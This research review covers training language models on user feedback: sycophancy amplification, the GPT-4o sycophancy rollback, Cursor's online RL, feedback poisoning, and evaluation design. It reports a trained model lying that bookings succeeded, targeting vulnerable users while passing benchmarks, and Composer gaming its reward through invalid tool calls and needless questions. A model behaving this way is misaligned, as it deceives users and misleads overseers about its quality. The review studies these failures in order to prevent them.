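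They also scored the prompts on seven criteria, such as whether a prompt was specific and whether it called for expert knowledge. The table shows the averages, from 0 to 1.

| Prompts | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.311 | 0.314 |
| Led to criticism | 0.231 | 0.317 |
| Led to praise | 0.181 | 0.331 |

In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were clearly the worst. Many were attempts to get around the model's safety training, and the users praised the model to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise had a higher average score than random ones, but only because of creativity, where they scored 0.546 and random ones 0.236. On the other six criteria, they averaged 0.295 and random ones 0.327. A model trained on praised answers would therefore get more practice in creative writing and less in precise technical work, even if none of the praise were malicious.

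Liu and colleagues don't say what share of the praise followed harmful answers, and the detector sorted some responses into the wrong one of the three groups. But even a small share matters for a method like KTO, which makes every praised answer more likely. Complaints don't seem to have the corresponding problem of penalizing refusals, which made up less than 3% of responses in every group and were about as common before complaints as before praise. Liu and colleagues used only the negative feedback in their main training method, partly for this reason.

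### What optimization does to a biased signal

A slight bias in the feedback can become a strong habit in the policy. The policy that maximizes reward with a KL penalty has the form

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, and flattery raises the learned reward by 0.2 without making the answer better. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or 7.4, and its share rises to 45%. If the developer then collects new feedback with the same bias and trains again from the new policy, the share reaches 86%. Random errors instead shrink all reward differences, so the policy changes less than it should.

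In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users reacted badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to make the user doubt whether the trip was a good idea.

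In another task, users talked about personal problems. Some rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits, while the others wanted sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from the description of their character and encouraged their habits while behaving properly with everyone else. The trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because few of the test prompts resembled conversations with those users. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behavior when trained this way.

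Williams and colleagues designed these users to be exploitable and admit that one of their four environments was unrealistic. The study therefore shows what a model can learn when some users reward harmful behavior, but not how many real users would reward it.

### Ratings and the sycophantic GPT-4o

Less than a year later, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

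OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with changes involving memory and more recent data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial separately. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the ratings, so how much they contributed to the sycophancy is unknown. The ratings were explicit feedback, but an implicit signal such as the message "Great, thanks!" comes from the same people and probably reflects the same liking for agreement.

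The checks before release had looked good. The small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model on the strength of the positive results. The A/B tests couldn't have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because they measured users' approval, which was the source of the bias.

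OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with advice that users later regret, but less with errors they never discover.

### Training on live use at Cursor

Cursor, a code editor, had already been training on live use. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It handled over 400 million requests a day and learned from which suggestions users accepted. In 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it,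 all within about five hours, so it can release several versions a day. The reward is so noisy that each update needs a large batch of interactions.

In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, and the measures are close to what the training rewards, so they are better evidence of whether the optimization worked than of whether the code improved.

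Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways Composer exploited the reward. One involved the tool calls Composer makes, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't discourage unnecessary ones, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

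Both exploits relied on missing data, a problem similar to silence in chat logs. If some outcomes leave no record, a model can raise its average reward by producing more of them.

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to hide in live use than in simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and object when the model cheats. This is plausible for broken calls and endless questions, which get in a programmer's way, but much less so for errors that users can't see or flattery they enjoy.

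### Deliberate manipulation and defenses

Some users may try to change the model on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with 7-billion-parameter models that a single ordinary user's ratings could change what a model told everyone, even when most of the training data was harmless. Developers have often assumed otherwise, expecting one person's ratings to disappear among everyone else's. General benchmark scores hardly changed, so a routine check for lost ability would miss this kind of manipulation.

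Filtering is the defense with the most direct evidence, but the results are mixed. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully. They tried four versions, including one with a list of principles and one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best everywhere. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognizing. In the conversations about personal problems, the filter recognized harmful answers well, but the model still became harmful because it generalized from borderline cases that the filter had let through.

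Adding safety data helped less. Even when up to 75% of the training data came from existing safety datasets, the model kept most of its harmful behavior in the conversations about personal problems. But its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a developer relying on them would have believed the problem was under control.

Even less evidence supports safety instructions. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the hindsight policy's prompt, so that it interprets a user's reply in light of them, but didn't test this. A safety instruction like the one in WildFeedback can keep harmful text out of the chosen response in a preference pair, but it doesn't help a method that reinforces whatever response the user praised.

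There is a clear reason to limit each user's influence, but none of these studies tested such a limit directly. In the example of the 20 frequent complainers, counting each person once reversed the majority. A limit should also make deliberate manipulation harder, although an attacker could open more accounts. It wouldn't have prevented the targeting that Williams and colleagues observed, because the model learned from many vulnerable users who each gave an ordinary amount of feedback.

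Developers can also hold back an update until it passes tests. Cursor does this with every version of Composer, and has found at least one exploit by monitoring the model in use. Testing works only if it checks for the right problems, as the GPT-4o release showed. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers may have to inspect outputs from the same kinds of conversation they trained on, since general tests can miss behavior that appears only with certain users. For a model that learns from millions of people, they would need to include the small groups whose feedback differs most from everyone else's.

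## Testing whether the feedback improved the model

A model trained on user feedback can improve for reasons unrelated to what the users wrote. A stronger model may have written the new responses, or a second attempt may be better than the first. RLHI included a control for such effects and found that they accounted for most of its gain. SDPO reported benchmark gains without such a control.

Two groups have tested the content of the feedback directly, and they disagree. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that it often made no difference or did harm. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the feedback does help, but that automatic judges don't detect the improvement.

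### Rewriting with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges each from LMSYS and WildChat in which their detector had found negative feedback, and had GPT-4o-mini write two new responses to each request. "Regeneration with semantics" used the request, the old response and the user's complaint, while "regeneration from scratch" used only the request. In the running example, both new responses would probably have three bullets, because the prompt specifies them, but only the one regenerated with semantics would leave out the methodology.

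A reward model then compared the responses, once with the complaint in its input and once without. The table shows how often the first response in each row won.

| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch against the logged response | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| With feedback against the logged response | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
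| With feedback against from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

The bottom row matters most. A reward model that isn't given the complaint should often prefer the version written from scratch, since the other version may follow wishes that aren't in the prompt. The 48% is harder to explain, because there the reward model was given the complaint and still didn't favor the responses written to address it.

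Some features of the experiment put the feedback version at a disadvantage, though. Its writer also read the old response and may have copied some of its weaknesses, while the other writer did not see it. The reward model's input also left out the response between the request and the complaint, so a complaint like "I asked for bullets" would have appeared without the paragraph it referred to.

The detector is a bigger worry because, in whole conversations, only 30% of the messages it labeled as negative feedback were negative according to the human labels. The paper's counts don't fit this figure well, so the true precision is uncertain. Suppose a user asks for a summary and then writes, "Now turn it into a poem." If the detector takes this for a complaint, GPT-4o-mini will answer the original request for a summary with a poem.

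The results weakly suggest that this happened often. On randomly chosen exchanges, GPT-4o-mini's fresh response beat the logged one 88% of the time in both datasets. On exchanges with a detected complaint, it won 86% and 90% of the time with the complaint hidden. If the complaints had marked unusually bad responses, those responses should have been easier to beat.

### Training on the rewritten responses

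Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, each time on 20,000 responses from GPT-4o-mini. They tested the fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, which has 80 handwritten two-part questions, and on 500 requests from WildBench, which are about five times as long and come from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers. MT-Bench scores go up to 10, and WildBench scores can be negative.

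| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, KTO | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| LMSYS, random requests, from scratch | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, complaints, from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, complaints, with feedback | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
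| WildChat, KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat, random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, complaints, with feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

With WildChat data, giving GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered Mistral's WildBench score from 51.7 to 31.8. The feedback version scored lower than the from-scratch version in all four WildBench comparisons, but higher in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and the same in the other.

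The KTO rows show a baseline that used only the polarity of the feedback, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did in 2024. KTO helped Mistral, which started out as a poor chat model, especially with WildChat data. It barely changed Vicuna's score on MT-Bench and lowered its score on WildBench. The comparison with the other rows isn't fair, because KTO learned from older models' responses, while the other runs were trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini.

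Choosing requests that had drawn a complaint didn't reliably help either. Liu and colleagues write that when GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch, this beat choosing requests at random in three of four settings on MT-Bench, but by their scores it did so in only two. On WildBench, random requests did better in all four comparisons, though only one of the differences was statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the split between the benchmarks. Targeted corrections may help with easy questions but not with hard ones. Alternatively, the split may come from how fully the requests are specified. WildBench requests tend to have clear and complete instructions, and a model trained on responses that follow unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. The second explanation is more convincing because it also accounts for the reward model's preferences.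 A summary without the methodology is a worse answer to a prompt that didn't ask for its removal, and training on such summaries can teach the model to leave things out unasked. The second explanation would also explain why WildChat's feedback hurt Mistral more than LMSYS's did, since the reward model, without the complaint in its input, preferred the WildChat revisions less often (9% against 19%).

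The MT-Bench gains may not hold on a different set of 80 questions. The reported variation of a few hundredths of a point comes from repeating the training five times and testing on the same 80 questions each time, so the significance tests don't account for variation between questions.

### Planted errors and real complaints

To find out whether feedback helps, Don-Yehiya and colleagues began with errors they had planted themselves. They took 500 hard prompts, mostly in mathematics and programming, with responses by OpenAI's o3, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert one error of each of four kinds:

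- Reversed cause: high inflation led to a rise in interest rates, and the altered text has the rise in interest rates causing the inflation.
- Missing detail: a command that deletes inactive accounts loses the condition that limits it to inactive ones.
- Swapped name: an instruction names the wrong software library.
- Reversed logic: an installation goes ahead only if the user is not an administrator.

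People who checked 64 of these responses agreed that 92% were now wrong. In creative writing, the figure was only 59% of 32 responses, so the main results exclude that category.

Gemini also wrote three user messages about each error, in the short, lazy style of someone typing on a phone. One gave the fix, one pointed to the problem, and one said only that the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the response with and without a message. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had removed the error.

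The message with the fix raised Gemini's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and Qwen's from 42.7% to 77.9%. The paper's breakdown by type of error gives Qwen 49.2% and 80.8%, so its gain was 32 to 35 points. Messages that only pointed to the problem raised the success rate by about 6 points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen. Even just "Wrong" raised it by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

So roughly a third of the gain came from simply signalling that there was an error. Developers might get that part without any user by adding a fixed sentence for free, such as "This answer contains a mistake". But that sentence would do harm when the answer was right, and even in this test a bare "Wrong" backfired in one category, reversed causes, where Gemini removed the error 79.6% of the time after such a message and 84.8% of the time without one.

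#### Filtering the real feedback

For the second half of the study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted complaints from real conversations and kept the 47.9% that Gemini 3 Flash classified as relevant to every future user with the same question. They instructed the model to classify feedback as relevant if it identifies a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or missing crucial information, and as irrelevant if it is a matter of taste, like "Make it shorter", or depends on the user's situation.

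The filter assigns one label to each piece of feedback. If the extractor returned "I asked for bullets. And leave out the methodology" as a single piece, either label would be wrong for half of it. Li and colleagues avoid this by splitting the message before they sort it into Fixes, Specs and Null. In their example, a user corrects a fact and repeats a length limit (both Fixes), asks for a kitchen analogy (a Spec) and requests an unrelated poem (Null). Under the other filter's instructions, a complaint about length could easily be mistaken for a preference, even when the prompt had set the limit.

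Liu and colleagues used everything the detector flagged, without a filter of this kind. The other study used only the half of the real feedback that a model classified as feedback anyone could have given, so the two studies tested different things.

#### What the judge preferred

On 1,000 filtered cases, feedback again raised the share of revisions that dealt with the complaint, from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions of each response without showing it the feedback. The last column covers only the cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

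| Data | Reviser | Judge preferred revision with feedback | Judge preferred revision without | Preferred revision with feedback where only it fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 27.2% | 37.8% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 34.3% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 32.5% | 55.4% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 51.8% | 54.0% of 274 |

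The last column is the main evidence that the judge makes mistakes. With real complaints, when only one revision had fixed the problem, the judge chose it just 34% to 54% of the time. An overall preference for the revision without feedback needn't be a mistake, because both revisions may have fixed the problem and that one may be better written.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that models are poor judges of errors they can't find themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the corrected one 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time for errors it needed feedback to fix. This gap fits their explanation, but it would also appear if some errors were harder than others both to fix and to spot.

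Style also seems to matter. Without feedback, a larger share of the changes were to tone, length and formatting. In another test, Gemini revised its first no-feedback attempt again, either with the user's message or without it. The judge preferred the version revised without the message, by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the version revised with the message had fixed the error, the judge still chose that version just 34.2% of the time.

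### How well the reply holds up

The results with planted errors are sound within the limits of the setup. The researchers knew what the error was, and the automatic check agreed well with people about whether a revision had removed it (a kappa of 0.81). But the same model planted the errors and wrote the simulated user's complaints, so the complaints were always based on exact information about what was wrong, which makes them more reliable than those of real users.

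The same check is much less reliable on real complaints, where its kappa with a human annotator was 0.24 on 63 cases. If the check and the annotator each accept about 60% of revisions, which is close to the average of the four success rates above, a kappa of 0.24 means they disagree on more than a third of cases. The last column of the table depends on the check being right about both revisions in each case, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes on real complaints are probably the check's mistakes.

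The measure is also circular, because it checks whether the revision did what the user asked for in their message, and only one of the two revisers had read that message. If the user's correction is wrong, a revision that adopts it could pass and one that keeps the correct figure could fail, though the filter should remove some of these messages. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the check an approximation on real data, which is fair, but the circularity means that the jump from 26% to 53% mainly shows that Qwen can follow an instruction. No person compared the revisions as a whole, because the annotators found such long and varied responses too hard to compare.

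The judge may have been able to see the errors. When it compared each original response with its corrupted copy, it preferred the original in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of error. Even if all of its misses had been among the 205 hard cases for Gemini, it would still have recognized the error in about four out of five of them. Yet it chose the corrected revision in only 54.6% of those cases. The more likely explanation is that the judge could detect the error when nothing else differed, but other differences outweighed or hid it when both responses had been rewritten. That is still a serious fault in a judge, but it gives little support to the paper's speculation that feedback contains information the models' weights lack. The judge also did much better with a third reviser, GPT-OSS-20B, choosing the corrected revision 95.2% of the time in a smaller test with planted errors.

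The argument helps explain only one of Liu and colleagues' two figures. A judge that isn't shown the complaint may well undervalue a response that addresses it, which would account for part of the 19%. But the reward model was given the complaint in the comparison that produced the 48%, so that result needs a different explanation. For example, the reward model may favor polished responses even when it is shown what the user wanted, or the detector may have reported complaints that users never made.

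The studies also used different baselines. In the 2026 study, both revisers started from the faulty response, while Liu and colleagues compared the feedback version with a response written from scratch. A strong model that starts from scratch has no planted error to find. Since a developer can always discard the old response, feedback is useful in practice only if it leads to better responses than writing from scratch, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

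Finally, they trained no models. They expect their findings to hold for training, but a judge that overlooks corrections can't easily explain the 20-point fall in Mistral's WildBench score. If GPT-4 had only missed improvements in the answers, the score should have stayed about the same. The answers must have become worse in some way GPT-4 could detect, whether in substance or only in polish. Testing the model on questions whose answers a program can check would help show which.

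### Judging with a checklist

When Shi and colleagues evaluated the models trained on WildFeedback, they gave the judge users' preferences to make up for its lack of information about what users want. GPT-4o reads the conversation, two responses, and a checklist of the preferences that the user expressed later. It writes an analysis of each response and picks one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Its instructions allow it to consider things that aren't on the list.

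This test is fairer than checking whether a revision addressed a complaint, because both models answer the original prompt without access to the user's later message. The test conversations also came from users who didn't appear in the training data, so a model can do well only if what it learned from other people's feedback also applies to these users.

To validate the method, six annotators applied it to 200 conversations, with at least two annotators on each. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 57.1% of the time (kappa 0.37), nearly as often as they agreed with one another (63.3%, kappa 0.44). The kappas imply that chance alone would produce agreement only about a third of the time, presumably because ties counted as a separate outcome, so both rates are better than they look. But even with the user's wishes written out for them, two people gave different verdicts on more than a third of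 the conversations. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, and detecting a difference of a few points between two models requires a large test set.

The annotators in the validation had the same checklist as GPT-4o, so the agreement figures show only that GPT-4o applies the checklist much as a person does. They don't show that the original user would have agreed with its judgments. They also don't show that the checklist brought GPT-4o closer to human judgment, because Shi and colleagues report no agreement figures for GPT-4o without the checklist.

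Like the filter for WildFeedback's training pairs, the checklist can reward responses that satisfy wishes the prompt doesn't support. Liu and colleagues suspect that this habit lowers WildBench scores. Shi and colleagues kept only typical preferences in their test set, so the test measures whether a model has learned what most dissatisfied users want.

### A better test

None of these studies can settle the dispute alone, but their parts fit together into an experiment that could. It would train several copies of one model on responses by the same writer, in equal numbers, and vary only what the writer sees:

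| Copy | What the writer sees | What the step from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random request | – |
| 2 | A request that drew a complaint | Choosing requests by complaint |
| 3 | The same request and the old response | Seeing the failed attempt |
| 4 | The same, plus "This answer contains a mistake" | Knowing that something is wrong |
| 5 | The same, but with the user's real reply in place of that sentence | What the user wrote |

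Liu and colleagues trained copies 1, 2 and 5. Copy 5 differs from copy 2 in three ways, so their result can't show which difference caused the harm. A sixth copy could use only the parts of each reply that ask for something the prompt already required. In the running example, its writer would see "I asked for bullets" but not the request about the methodology. If copy 6 did well on WildBench and copy 5 did badly, the cause would be the requests that weren't in the prompt.

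The test conversations should come from users whose messages appear nowhere in the training data. One person's complaints resemble each other, so if the data were split only by conversation, a model could score well by learning the tastes of a few frequent complainers. The test set should also include conversations without complaints, because a change made to satisfy users who complain can annoy the others.

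#### Two judges and their errors

Each comparison needs two judges, one that sees the user's later message and one that doesn't. If both prefer copy 5, the feedback taught it something that was already called for in the prompts. If only the judge that sees the later message prefers it, the model has learned user preferences that aren't stated in the prompts, which may suit personalization but not a model for everyone. If neither prefers it, somebody should read a sample by hand before deciding whether the model or the judge is at fault.

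The judges' own mistakes belong in the calculation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes to build a judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate, instead of treating its verdicts as the truth. In the simplest version of this idea, a judge accepts a share t of the good responses and a share f of the bad ones. If it accepts a share a of all responses, the real share of good ones is

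$$p = \frac{a - f}{t - f}$$

If t is 0.8 and f is 0.2, Qwen's shares on real complaints change from 26% without feedback and 53% with it to 10% and 55%, so the benefit of feedback grows from 27 points to 45. But the judge may wrongly accept more revisions when they visibly obey the complaint. If f is 0.4 for the revisions written with feedback, their corrected share is 33% and the benefit shrinks to about 23 points. A developer therefore has to measure the judge's error rates against human verdicts separately for each kind of response. The 63 human verdicts in the 2026 study are too few for that. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes an extension for judges whose reliability varies across responses.

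#### What got worse

A developer doesn't need a judge when a program can check the answer, such as whether code passes its tests or text meets a word limit. Other checks should look for particular habits that the feedback might have taught, because a higher average can hide a new fault. In the running example, the developer could ask each copy to summarize 200 new reports, without mentioning methodology, and count how many summaries cover it. If copy 2 includes it in 80% of them and copy 5 in 40%, copy 5 has learned to leave it out by default, although only some users wanted that. A second set of prompts that ask for the methodology would show whether copy 5 leaves it out even when told to include it. The developer should also test for flattery and for agreement with false corrections.

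#### A trial with people

All of this still relies on what people wanted from an older model. The last step is to assign users at random to copy 2 or copy 5 without telling them which they have. Each user should keep the same copy across conversations, so that expectations from one copy don't carry over to the other.

Such a trial has to be large. If 10% of conversations with copy 2 contain a complaint and 9% with copy 5 do, the developer needs about 13,500 conversations per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number is higher if a few users supply many of the conversations. Side-by-side choices are more efficient, since about 780 give the same chance of detecting a 55% preference.

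However, complaints and choices both measure approval, and ChatGPT's users approved of the sycophantic GPT-4o at first. The trial should also record something that doesn't depend on the user's immediate reaction. Experts could check a sample of summaries against the original reports without knowing which copy wrote each one. The developer could also ask users a week later whether they used the summary and what they had to fix.
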